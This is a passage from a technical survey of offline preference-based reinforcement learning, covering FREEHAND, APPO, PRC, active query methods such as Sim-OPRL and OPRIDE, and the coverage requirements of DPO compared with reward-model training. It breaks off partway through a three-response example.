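The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues requires features known in advance and a reward that is linear in them. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) also judge each policy by its worst plausible reward. However, they allow any class of reward functions, including neural networks, and rewards that depend on a whole trajectory. The data still need to cover only one comparator policy, but the worst case becomes very hard to compute. Two later methods try to avoid this difficulty.

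### Trajectories and two data distributions

A trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) records H steps. At each step the policy picks an action in the current state, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. The true reward r*(τ) is one number between 0 and r_max for the whole trajectory. It can be a sum of rewards for the separate steps, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can also depend on the trajectory as a whole, as when an essay is judged on whether it contradicts itself. The best action at a late step can therefore depend on everything that came before it, so the candidate policies may use the full history.

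The dataset holds n comparisons. In each one, trajectories τ⁰ and τ¹ are drawn independently from distributions μ₀ and μ₁, and a person marks the one they prefer. In language-model training, both distributions are usually the reference policy, but they can differ, for example when people compare an old robot controller with a new one. The probability that τ¹ wins is Φ(r*(τ¹) − r*(τ⁰)), where the link function Φ is increasing. If Φ is the sigmoid, this is the BTL model.

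The learner chooses a class R of candidate reward functions with values between 0 and r_max. The theory assumes that R contains r* and, for now, that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions. The second assumption always holds in language modelling, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token.

### FREEHAND step by step

Zhan and colleagues call their algorithm FREEHAND. It starts with the usual maximum-likelihood fit r̂. It then keeps every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well:

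R(D) = {r in R : log-likelihood of r ≥ log-likelihood of r̂ − ζ}.

Finally, it returns the policy with the best worst-case gain over this set:

π̂ = the policy π that maximises min over r in R(D) of {J_r(π) − E_ref[r]}.

Here J_r(π) is the expected reward of π if r were the true reward. E_ref[r] is the average of r over a reference distribution of trajectories, μ_ref, which the user chooses.

The slack ζ must be large enough for the set to contain r*. For a finite class of K functions, a slack of log(K/δ) is enough with probability at least 1 − δ. If r* generates the labels, the ratio of any other fixed function's likelihood to that of r* has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. A union bound then covers all K functions at once. With 1,000 functions and δ = 0.05, the slack is about 9.9. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace K with a bracketing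 number, the number of functions needed to enclose all the predicted win probabilities to within 1/n. For linear rewards with d features, its logarithm is d up to log factors.

The set allows a wide range of rewards for responses that appear in few comparisons. In the three-response example from the first section, the third response appeared in two informative comparisons and, with bad luck, won both. A reward function that puts it four units below the other two loses only about 8 units of log-likelihood, so it stays in the set when the slack is 9.9. A policy that relies on the third response therefore gets a very low worst-case score. The first two responses were compared with each other 47 times. If they split those comparisons about evenly, the set allows a gap of at most about 1.3 units between them.

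### Why the gain is relative to a reference

Comparisons do not identify the level of rewards, but a worst case over absolute values can depend on it. Suppose the labels for two trajectories, A and B, leave open whether A is better by 1 unit or worse by 0.5. Rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B fit the first possibility. Rewards of 0 for A and 0.5 for B fit the second, and so do rewards of 3 and 3.5, because both pairs give the same win probabilities.

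Without a reference, the result depends on which of these the class R contains. With (2, 1) and (0, 0.5) in the set, the worst value is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the method picks B. With (2, 1) and (3, 3.5), the worst values are 2 and 1, so it picks A. Subtracting the reward of B removes this dependence, because A's worst gain over B is −0.5 in both cases and the method returns B. If A were the reference, the method would return A, so the reference acts as a default, as in the linear analysis.

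### The coefficient C_r

For a candidate reward function r, let e(τ) = r*(τ) − r(τ) be its error. Zhan and colleagues measure coverage of a policy π by

C_r(π) = sup over r in R of (E_π[e] − E_ref[e]) / √(E[(e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹))²]),

and set it to zero if this is negative. In the denominator, τ⁰ comes from μ₀ and τ¹ from μ₁. The numerator is how far r underestimates the gain of π over the reference. The denominator is the typical error of r on pairs like those in the dataset. C_r is therefore the worst factor by which a small error on the data can grow into an error about π. It is infinite if some function in the class agrees with r* on every pair the data can contain and still gets π wrong.

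If μ_ref = μ₁, then C_r ≤ √C_tr, where C_tr is the largest value of π(τ)/μ₀(τ) over all trajectories and π(τ) is the probability that π produces τ. The numerator of C_r is the average of e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹) with τ⁰ from π and τ¹ from μ₁. By Jensen's inequality, it is at most the root of the average square. That average square is at most C_tr times its value when τ⁰ is drawn from μ₀ instead, and dividing by the denominator gives the bound. Only μ₀ has to cover the comparator, so μ₁ could even be a single fixed trajectory against which people judge all the others, much like the comparison graph in which every item is compared with one central item.

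For an unrestricted reward class with μ₀ = μ₁ = μ_ref, a direct calculation gives C_r = √((C^π − 1)/2), where C^π is the average density ratio over whole trajectories. This is close to √C_tr but does not reach it, as Zhan and colleagues say it does. The expression is the same as the one for the linear coefficient when every response has its own feature.

When the reward is linear, r(τ) = θᵀφ(τ), C_r is bounded by a measure of feature coverage. The numerator is (θ* − θ)ᵀ(φ_π − φ_ref), where φ_π and φ_ref are average feature vectors, and the denominator is the length of θ* − θ measured by the covariance Σ of feature differences. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C_r is at most √((φ_π − φ_ref)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ_π − φ_ref)). This bound is the coefficient of Zhu and colleagues with φ_ref as the reference vector and no added λ.

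For the same data and comparator, the reward class can greatly change the number of comparisons in the guarantee. Suppose trajectories have 20 steps and two possible actions, 0 and 1, at each step. Each action in the data is chosen by a fair coin flip, and the comparator always picks action 1. Each trajectory then has probability 2⁻²⁰ in the data, so C_tr is about a million and √C_tr is 1,024. If rewards can be any function of the trajectory, C_r is about 724. If the reward is instead a sum over steps, with an unknown weight for picking action 1 at each step, C_r is √10, or about 3.2. The number of comparisons grows with C_r², which is about 524,000 in the first case and 10 in the second.

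The coefficient is also zero when the policy is the reference itself, because the two averages in the numerator are then equal for every r. The reference's gain over itself is zero by definition, so estimating it takes no data, whereas a learner that observes rewards needs data to estimate the value of even a well-covered policy.

### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 1 (2023) states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

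J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C_r(π*) · κ · √(c·log(𝒩/δ)/n).

In this bound, c is a universal constant and 𝒩 is the bracketing number of the class at scale 1/n. The factor κ is one divided by the smallest slope of Φ between −r_max and r_max, and is unrelated to the coverage coefficient κ(π) of the linear analysis. This single-policy guarantee holds for all comparator policies at once, each with its own C_r.

By the likelihood argument above, r* is in the set R(D) with high probability. A standard result on maximum likelihood then shows that, for every function in the set, the mean-square error in predicted win probabilities over pairs drawn from μ₀ and μ₁ is at most a constant times log(𝒩/δ)/n. Since the slope of Φ is at least 1/κ, an error of x in a win probability means an error of at most κx in the reward gap. The mean-square error in reward gaps is therefore at most κ² times the mean-square error in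 win probabilities.

The pessimism argument of the first section now applies, with the worst-case gain as the lower bound. It leaves only the error at the comparator π*, so the suboptimality is at most the true gain of π* minus its worst-case gain. This difference is the numerator of C_r for one function in the set, so it is at most C_r times the root-mean-square error on the data pairs. Multiplying the two bounds gives the theorem.

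If the comparator is the reference itself, C_r is zero, so the bound is zero and the output is at least as good as the reference on the same event of probability 1 − δ. This is why Zhan and colleagues recommend setting μ_ref to one of the data distributions. With μ_ref = μ₁, the output is no worse than the source of the second trajectories, and it can fall short of the source of the first by at most the bound with C_r = 1.

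The guarantee requires a reference that some policy can produce. A mixture of several policies qualifies, since a policy that remembers the history can imitate it, but trajectories selected by their outcome may not. The learner also usually has only samples from μ₁ and must average over them, so its output is no worse than the reference up to an error of order √(log(1/δ)/n).

### The cost of the link function

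For the sigmoid, κ = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max), which takes the place of 1/γ in the linear analysis. With a reward range of 5, the sigmoid's slope at the edge of the range is 0.0066, so κ is about 150. The required number of comparisons scales with κ², which is about 22,600. With a reward range of 1, κ² would be 26, and the same absolute accuracy would take nearly 900 times fewer comparisons.

If c = 1, C_r = 2, the logarithm is 10, the range is 5 and the target accuracy is 0.5 (a tenth of the range), the theorem's sample size is about 3.6 million comparisons.

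As in the linear analysis, the proof probably gives a looser bound than necessary by including κ² instead of κ. The same maximum-likelihood argument also bounds the Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between distributions and is more sensitive when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For the sigmoid, a reward error of size g produces a Hellinger distance of at least order g/√κ. Using this distance in the proof would leave a single factor of κ and reduce the 3.6 million comparisons to about 24,000. In the linear case, Theorem 1 recovers the bound of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors, with the actual range of the rewards in the exponent instead of a product of norm bounds.

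### When the learner does not know the environment

The learner may not know the physics that determine a robot's next state. In the extended version of FREEHAND, the learner also fits a model of the environment for each step by maximum likelihood, using the state changes in both trajectories of every pair. It keeps all the models that fit nearly as well as the best one, then takes the worst case over reward functions and environment models jointly.

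Theorem 4 (2023) adds a second term to the bound:

H · r_max · C_P(π*) · √(c·log(H𝒩_P/δ)/n),

where 𝒩_P is the bracketing number of the class of environment models. The coefficient C_P has the same form as C_r. It compares the average error of a model on the states and actions that π* visits with its root-mean-square error on those in the data, and takes the worst step and the worst model. The argument used for C_r bounds it by the square root of a density ratio, but this ratio concerns one state and action at a time, and the two data distributions count together, half and half. The data therefore have to include each step that the comparator takes, in either half of the pairs. They need not include its trajectories in full.

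This is a weaker requirement than C_r can impose. Learning the rewards can still require coverage of whole trajectories, as in the 20-step example when rewards can be any function of the trajectory. The new term also contains no κ, because the learner sees state changes directly instead of inferring them from choices. With ten steps and a range of 5, the new term's leading factor is 50, compared with 150 for the reward term.

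The safety property is weaker here. C_r is still zero for the reference policy, but C_P is not, because a wrong model of the environment can also give a wrong value for that policy. With μ_ref = μ₁, C_P is at most √2 for the reference, so the output policy can be worse than the reference by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n.

### Replacing the confidence set with a game

FREEHAND is hard to run. For each candidate policy, it must find the reward function that gives the policy the lowest value within a set defined by a likelihood constraint. If the reward functions are neural networks, this set is hard to search because it has no simple shape. The algorithm must also optimise the policy while this worst-case function changes with it, and if the transitions are unknown, it must minimise over transition models as well.

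Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the requirement that the reward function lie inside the set with a penalty. The penalty, −β times the reward function's log-likelihood, is added to the quantity being minimised, and gradient steps then alternate between the policy and the reward. Both gradients need only sampled trajectories and labels. Zhan and colleagues give no proof or experiment for this method and do not say how to choose β. If β is small, the reward function can fit the labels poorly, and if it is large, the method becomes the greedy one again.

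Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version with a guarantee, which they call APPO. It uses n labelled comparisons and a second set of m trajectory pairs without labels, all from one data policy μ. First it fits a reward model r̂ to the labels and a model of the environment to the unlabelled trajectories. It then plays a game over T rounds. In each round, one player picks the reward function r that minimises

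(gain of the current policy over μ under r) + λ · E|{r(τ⁰) − r(τ¹)} − {r̂(τ⁰) − r̂(τ¹)}|.

The second term measures how much, on average, r and r̂ differ in the reward gap they assign to a pair of trajectories. The other player then updates the policy by multiplying the probability of each action by the exponential of its estimated value under r. The output is an equal mixture of the T policies.

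The weight λ serves the same purpose as the confidence set. Let C_TR be the largest ratio π*(τ)/μ(τ) over trajectories. A reward r can undervalue the comparator relative to r̂ by at most C_TR times the average disagreement between r and r̂. When λ is at least C_TR, this is no more than the penalty. The reward player chooses r over r̂ only if r lowers the current policy's score by at least the penalty. So, up to estimation error, the adversarial reward lowers the comparator's score by no more than it lowers the current policy's. The policy updates ensure that the mixture does well against the comparator under those same rewards.

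APPO also avoids running the policy in the environment. A policy's gain over μ equals a sum, over the states and actions in the data, of the value of what the policy would do in each state minus the value of what μ did. APPO therefore optimises over value functions and derives the reward function that each one implies. Both optimisations are standard in deep learning.

The assumptions are stronger than FREEHAND's in some respects. A trajectory's reward must be the sum of its per-step rewards, and the class of value functions must contain the value function of every policy under every candidate reward. The user must also set λ above C_TR, which is unknown in practice.

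Theorem 4.1 (2025) bounds the suboptimality by a constant times

C_TR · κ · √(H·log(|R|/δ)/n) + (a term in m) + r_max · H · √(log|A|/T),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions for a step and |A| is the number of actions. Kang and Oh describe their requirement for labelled data as matching that of FREEHAND. It does so in n and κ, but not in coverage. The number of comparisons grows with C_TR² for APPO and with C_r² for FREEHAND, and C_r² is at most the density ratio itself. If the ratio is 100, that is 10,000 against at most 100. The loss comes from the penalty, which averages absolute errors, so the density ratio enters without the square root that Jensen's inequality provided before. A footnote allows a ratio of reward errors in place of C_TR, which could narrow the gap.

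APPO is computable, but the amount of unlabelled data it needs grows as 1/ε⁴ in the target accuracy ε, compared with 1/ε² for FREEHAND. The rate is higher because the number of policies that can arise over T rounds grows with T, and T must grow as 1/ε². The printed proof leaves out the weight λ when it bounds the sampling error of the penalty. Restoring λ multiplies most of the term in m by C_TR, so the amount of unlabelled data needed should also grow with C_TR².

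Kang and Oh tested a practical version on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 500 or 1,000 labelled pairs of 25-step segments. They used datasets on which learning fails if the rewards are random or constant, whereas some offline benchmarks can be solved even with the wrong rewards. The strongest baseline, MR, fits a reward model and then trains an ordinary offline algorithm on its predicted rewards.

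| Task (500 comparisons) | APPO | MR | Training on true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press, with wall | 64.3% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Dial turn | 81.0% | 61.4% | 75.4% |
| Lever pull | 75.8% | 79.3% | 98.5% |
| Sweep | 26.8% | 87.0% | 98.3% |

These are average success rates over five runs. Across all 16 combinations of task and dataset size, APPO beat MR in eight and lost in eight. APPO's average rank among the five methods was 2.1, and MR's was 2.3. Provable pessimism therefore didn't reduce performance on average, but it didn't clearly improve it either. The tests also provide little evidence about the theorem, because the practical version drops the environment model and the labels had none of the randomness that the theory assumes. A program labelled the pairs from the true reward and declared a tie when the difference was small.

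### Restricting the actions instead

*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, PRC, that does not evaluate policies by their worst case. PRC fits a reward model to the labels and a second model that imitates the behaviour in the data. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that is greedy for the fitted reward, but allows only actions to which the imitation model gives a probability (or density) of at least p. In the terms of the first section, PRC shrinks the set of candidate policies until all of them are reasonably well covered, whereas FREEHAND keeps every candidate and gives the poorly covered ones low scores. PRC therefore excludes a good action just below the threshold, however strongly the labels favour it.

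Xu and colleagues do not prove a bound on suboptimality, and the threshold alone would not give a useful one. With discrete actions, the threshold p keeps the density ratio at each step below 1/p, but these ratios multiply over a trajectory. With p = 0.1 and 20 steps, the trajectory ratio is only guaranteed to be below 10²⁰.

For continuous actions, the implementation predicts one typical action for each state and allows actions within a box of fixed size around it. This suits data in which behaviour in a given state is similar each time. If half the trajectories steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the predicted action can lie between the two, where the data contain no actions.

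The experiments used nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots from the D4RL benchmark, each with a million synthetic comparisons of 20-step clips. PRC scored 670 in total across the nine, against 587 for a reward model followed by an offline algorithm and 530 for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Training on the true rewards scored 731. Without pessimism the total was 521, so the KL penalty hardly helped. In the training runs that Xu and colleagues plot, PRC's score on the learned reward and its true score rose together, while the two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions for the two weaker methods.

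The set-up favours PRC in two ways. Its reported score is that of the best policy found at any point in training, which can only be identified using the true reward. PRC also trains by acting in the simulator, while the offline algorithm that produced the 587 learns only from the recorded data. FREEHAND's theorem is uninformative about results like these because the factor κ is too large. Rewards per step lay between −1 and 1, so the total rewards of two 20-step clips can differ by up to 40, and for a range of 40, κ is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

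## Choosing which pairs to have judged

Recorded behaviour is often easier to collect than human judgments. A hospital may hold thousands of treatment histories while its doctors have time to compare only a few hundred pairs. The learner still cannot act in the environment, but it can choose which pairs people judge, and a good choice can let it learn much more from a small number of labels.

The unlabelled trajectories provide environment coverage, and the labelled pairs provide reward coverage. Environment coverage, which FREEHAND's coefficient C_P measures, is how well the recorded steps include those the comparator would take, so that the learner can predict their consequences. Reward coverage is how well the labelled pairs determine the reward of the comparator's trajectories. Once recording ends, environment coverage is fixed, but reward coverage still depends on which pairs the learner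 sends to the judges.

### Judging the worst-covered pair

For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose feature difference z has the largest zᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹z, where Σ_D is the covariance matrix of the feature differences labelled so far. They propose this rule for online exploration, but it works equally well on a fixed pool of unlabelled pairs.

In the earlier example, 99% of the pairs were A–B and 1% were B–C, and C's coefficient measured from B was 10. A learner that uses this rule to pick pairs from such a pool soon switches to B–C pairs, then divides its labels about equally between the two types, which lowers the coefficient to √2. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the coefficient, so a guarantee against C takes about 50 times fewer labels. A guarantee against A takes about twice as many, because A–B pairs now get only half the labels.

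The rule is most useful when the data cover a few directions badly and the rest well. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) analyses this case for data with d feature dimensions, of which d* are sparse. The selected pairs need to cover only the d* sparse dimensions, so each pair counts as d/d* fully informative samples. With 50 dimensions, 5 of them sparse, each pair counts as ten such samples.

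Without such a head start, covering every direction takes many labels. If λ is negligible, the value of zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z averages exactly d over the labelled pairs, whichever pairs the learner chooses, so some pair has a coefficient of at least √d. But the pessimistic guarantee needs coverage only in the direction from the reference vector to the comparator. If one available pair lies exactly along that direction, putting every label on it gives a coefficient of 1. With 100 features, uniform coverage can thus take 100 times as many labels as covering the comparator's direction alone.

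The learner doesn't know in advance which comparator is best, so it can't put all its labels on one pair, but it can use early labels to rule out poor candidates. If C loses 19 of its first 20 comparisons with B, measuring the gap more precisely wastes labels. The rule of Zhu and colleagues would keep comparing them, because it chooses pairs from their features without using the answers. The rule is a step-by-step version of D-optimal design, a classical method that chooses measurements to maximize the determinant of the covariance matrix.

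*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares such methods on Anthropic HH, a public set of human judgments of chatbot answers, with labels arriving in batches of 50. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which selects pairs whose outcome the current model predicts with low confidence, started more slowly and eventually matched the paper's own method. The paper measured how accurately the reward model predicted which answer people preferred, but greater accuracy does not necessarily lead to a better policy. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they fitted preferences led to policies of similar quality when results were aggregated over 12 offline control tasks.

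### Sim-OPRL: asking about simulated trajectories

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose queries according to which policies might still be optimal. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, first fits a model of the environment to the unlabelled trajectories, along with a measure of its uncertainty. It then repeats four steps until the label budget runs out:

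1. Build FREEHAND's confidence set of reward functions from the labels so far.
2. For each reward function in the set, find the best policy under a pessimistic model of the environment. Together these policies form the candidate set.
3. Find the two candidates whose trajectories cause the most disagreement among the remaining reward functions about which one wins.
4. Simulate one trajectory from each, have a person compare them, and refit the reward.

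At the end, the algorithm picks its policy by FREEHAND's worst-case rule.

The search for queries uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of the environment. It favors policies that would be excellent under some plausible reward, because a label can help show whether that reward is right. It penalizes policies that look excellent only because of guesses about unrecorded transitions, which a label cannot correct.

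Pace and colleagues compare this with OPRL, an earlier method that takes its pairs from the dataset, either at random or by uncertainty. Theorem 5.1 (2024) bounds the suboptimality for dataset pairs by

H·r_max·C_P(π*)·√(c·log(H𝒩_P/δ)/N) + 2ακ·C_R(π*)·√(c·log(𝒩/δ)/n),

where N is the number of recorded transitions, n is the number of labelled pairs, and κ is the factor for the link function, as in FREEHAND. The reward coefficient C_R is the average disagreement on pairs that set the comparator against a reference, divided by the average disagreement on random pairs from the dataset. The factor α is 1 for random pairs and, according to the theorem, at most 1 for uncertainty sampling.

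Theorem 6.1 (2024) gives the bound for simulated pairs. The environment term is the same, but the reward term drops C_R and becomes 2κ√(c·log(𝒩/δ)/n). The algorithm queries the candidates that disagree most, so the labels cover the best offline policy by design.

Simulation helps because environment coverage is measured over single steps, while reward coverage is measured over whole trajectories. In the earlier example with 20 coin-flip steps, the comparator's full trajectory appears about once in a million recordings, but each of its steps appears half the time. A model can learn the steps and combine them into a trajectory for someone to judge. If the model is wrong, the label is still valid for the trajectory shown, but that trajectory may be impossible in the real environment.

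The printed proofs make the reward term too small. They show that each plausible reward function has a small average error on the labelled pairs, then apply the same bound to the largest disagreement at each pair. Different reward functions can cause the largest disagreement at different pairs, so the second quantity can be larger, by a factor of up to √d for linear rewards with d features. The argument for α ≤ 1 also has a gap, because uncertainty sampling picks pairs that are uncertain before labelling, while the proof requires them to be more uncertain than average after labelling. Correcting the first error should add a factor for the complexity of the reward class without reintroducing C_R.

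### How many labels Sim-OPRL saves

The experiments measured how many labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the optimum on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over six runs. The last column shows PbOP, which can act in the real environment.

| Environment | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | PbOP (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (five states) | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
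| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| MiniGrid, four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment simulator | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed the fewest labels of the offline methods in every environment, but its saving over uncertainty sampling ranged from about a quarter in the two grid environments to nearly nine tenths in the Star MDP. Pace and colleagues use the Star MDP to illustrate the weakness of pairs drawn from the dataset. Its recorded trajectories all pass through a state with negative reward, so comparing two of them provides little information about that state. A simulated pair can include one trajectory that passes through the state and one that avoids it. Removing pessimism about the environment from either the simulations or the final policy lowered performance in the Star MDP.

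Better data also reduced the number of labels needed. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Sim-OPRL needed 50 labels with data from a random policy, 36 with medium-quality data and 30 with a mixture of medium and expert data. With 30 labels, Sim-OPRL's final scores on these datasets were 49, 69 and 80, and those of uncertainty sampling were 47, 63 and 72. The difference on random data is well within the error margins. In the Star MDP, data from an optimal policy were an exception, because all the trajectories were alike and comparing them taught the learner almost nothing.

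A program generated the labels from the true reward, so these results do not show how well people judge simulated trajectories. Pace and colleagues see one advantage in medicine, where doctors could compare synthetic patients without access to real records.

### OPRIDE: asking about differences in value

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, keep to pairs from the dataset but measure uncertainty differently. OPRIDE fits several reward models to resampled versions of the labels and trains a value function for each with a standard offline algorithm. For two value functions V₁ and V₂, it asks about the pair of trajectories τ and τ′ with the largest

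|{V₁(τ) − V₂(τ)} − {V₁(τ′) − V₂(τ′)}|.

If τ's value is 3 units higher than τ′'s under V₁ and 2 units lower under V₂, the score is 5. If it is 10 units higher under both, the score is 0, however uncertain the rewards of individual steps are.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the choice with an example in which two actions end the episode with unknown rewards between −1 and 1, and two others earn nothing immediately but lead to states with high returns. A method that seeks disagreement about rewards compares the first two actions, although the optimal policy would take neither.

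After collecting the labels, OPRIDE also applies a form of pessimism. For the 30% of each training batch whose value estimates vary most, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7, so that uncertain long-run rewards count for less.

Theorem 4 (2026) bounds the expected suboptimality by a constant times

√(C†·log(N|Q||Π|)/(N(1−γ)²)) + √(κ·d_E·log(n|R|)/(n(1−γ))).

N is the size of the unlabelled dataset, n is the number of labels and γ is the discount factor. |Q|, |Π| and |R| are the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and return differences. C† measures how well the data cover the optimal policy, so the first term is again the environment term. The eluder dimension d_E is roughly the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which each answer remains unpredictable from the earlier ones. It replaces a reward coverage coefficient, much as the correction to Sim-OPRL's theorem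 would.

This theorem has the form of a single-policy guarantee, but its proof uses C† to bound the estimation error of the queried policies as well as that of the optimal one. Pessimism does not remove that error, so the proof requires data that cover every candidate policy the algorithm might query. The analysed algorithm also runs the chosen policies to obtain trajectories, which an offline learner cannot do. For queries restricted to the dataset, Theorem 9 (2026) adds a term of order √(C·log(N|R|)/(N(1−γ))), which more labels do not shrink. Here C is the largest ratio, over states, of the optimal policy's visit frequency to the frequency in the data. Yang and colleagues omit the proof of Theorem 9, which would have to explain how coverage of single states is enough to learn rewards from comparisons of trajectories.

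The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Every method used ten labels per task, each comparing two 50-step segments, and then trained its policy with the same offline algorithm. The table gives average normalised scores over 24 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and six maze tasks from AntMaze.

| Method | How it chooses queries | Meta-World | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRIDE | Disagreement about values | 61 | 57 |
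| IDRL | Information about the optimal policy | 53 | 53 |
| Preference Transformer | No active selection | 36 | 50 |
| OPRL | Disagreement about rewards | 33 | 27 |

An ablation on seven Meta-World tasks compared ways of choosing queries, with the same discount adjustment throughout. Random queries averaged 58, those chosen by reward disagreement 57, and those chosen by OPRIDE's rule 83. Most of OPRIDE's gain over reward disagreement came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping an object, where reward disagreement scored 10 and 18 and OPRIDE scored 79 on both. With so few labels, choosing pairs by reward uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random, whereas it clearly beat random choice in most of the Sim-OPRL experiments.

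Yang and colleagues also trained policies with every reward set to zero. On six of the seven tasks tested, both OPRL and Preference Transformer scored below the zero-reward policy, so training on a reward learned from ten labels worked worse than training on a reward of zero. OPRIDE scored higher than the zero-reward policy on all seven, but on the pushing task the scores were close, at 59 and 57.5, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that the labels mattered.

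They also collected human judgments for five Atari games, with 15 people each making 50 comparisons per game. OPRIDE scored highest in all five, with 257 to IDRL's 154 in Breakout and 17.8 to 15.3 in Pong.

### What labels cannot repair

No choice of pairs can make up for behaviour missing from the dataset. OPRIDE takes its pairs from the dataset, so it cannot include a missing action in a query. Sim-OPRL could simulate the action, but its environment model would have no data on the consequences. Even a correct judgment of the simulated trajectory would not show whether the action leads to it. If the comparator relies on the missing action and the class of environment models allows different consequences for it, C_P is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

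The loss from imperfect environment coverage also affects how many labels are needed. Let ε_T be the loss that would remain if the learner knew the true reward but had to plan from the recordings. For a target loss ε above ε_T, Pace and colleagues put the number of labels at order log(1/δ)/(ε − ε_T)². With a target of 20 points, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of labels. If ε_T is 20 or more, no number of labels guarantees the target.

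A learner can still beat ε_T by luck. Pace and colleagues give an example in which one action earns 0.8 on average and another earns 0.4, but the recordings leave much more doubt about the first action. A pessimistic learner that knows the reward picks the second action and loses 0.4. If it doesn't know the reward, it rates both actions at zero and may pick the better one by chance.

OPRIDE's scores level off as labels accumulate, which is consistent with a limit of this kind. On a disassembly task, the score was 27 with 10 labels, 37 with 50 and 38 with 100. The limit could equally come from the offline algorithm that trains the policy.

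This limit does not apply in language modelling, where the learner knows the environment. A developer can have people judge any text, including answers the reference policy almost never gives. Pace and colleagues suggest that simulating responses from near-optimal policies could work better there than the uncertainty sampling now in use, but they did not test it.

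## Direct preference optimization and the need to cover every response

Many developers of language models skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023. DPO takes less computation because there is no second model to train and no need to sample from the policy during training. It derives from the same objective as the older method, which fits a reward model first, and several researchers described the two as equivalent. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs a form of all-policy concentrability, while the older method can work under a weaker coverage condition if its reward model has bounded outputs.

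### Two methods that use the same labels

Both methods aim to maximise a penalised objective,

J_β(π) = E_π[r*(x,a)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over the policy's own responses, and β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. The best policy has a closed form,

π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x)·exp(r*(x,a)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

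The two-stage method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, first fits a reward model r̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood under the BTL model. It then samples responses from the current policy, scores them with r̂, and updates the policy to raise the average score minus the KL penalty. This second stage usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO).

DPO uses the closed form in reverse. Every policy π is the optimum for some reward, namely r_π(x,a) = β·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. Comparisons cannot identify that constant, so it drops out of the BTL likelihood. DPO therefore puts this implicit reward into the likelihood and maximises the average of

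log σ(r_π(x,a⁺) − r_π(x,a⁻)),

where a⁺ is the winning response and a⁻ the losing one.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logarithm of the sigmoid in DPO's loss with a squared error. It pushes the gap log(π(a⁺)/π_ref(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π_ref(a⁻)) towards 1/(2β). If a beats b with probability p, the gap between them that minimizes the expected loss is (2p − 1)/(2β), so IPO doesn't need the BTL model.

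The literature calls the two-stage method "online" because it samples from the policy during training. The learned reward r̂ scores those samples and no person judges them, so sampling adds no information about which responses people prefer. Both methods learn from the same fixed labels.

### Covering every policy, or only those near the reference

Song and colleagues assume that the compared responses come from π_ref. Global coverage means that π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ≤ C_glo for every policy, prompt and response. This is all-policy concentrability with the maximum ratio, so C_glo is one divided by the reference probability of the rarest response. As in the first section, this value is at least the number of possible responses, which is about 10^470 for texts of 100 tokens.

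The weaker condition, KL-ball coverage, requires a bounded ratio only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most some radius ε_kl. The bound, C_KL, depends on this radius. If the reference never gives some response, C_glo is infinite, but C_KL is still finite because a policy with finite KL divergence from the reference never gives that response either.

However, a language model gives every text a positive probability, and C_KL is then smaller than C_glo by at most a factor of log(C_glo)/ε_kl. Take a policy that copies the reference except that, with probability p, it gives the rarest response, whose reference probability is q. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most p·log(1/q), so it stays inside the ball if p = ε_kl/log(1/q). Its density ratio on the rarest response is at least p/q. Since C_glo = 1/q, it follows that C_KL ≥ C_glo·ε_kl/log C_glo. For 100-token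 texts and a KL radius of 40, C_KL is at least 3.7 × 10^468.

### Three responses, one of them never compared

Proposition 4.1 (2024) shows how DPO can fail without global coverage. Suppose one prompt has responses A, B and C, and the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. The true rewards of A and B are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy then gives A 73% of the time and B 27%.

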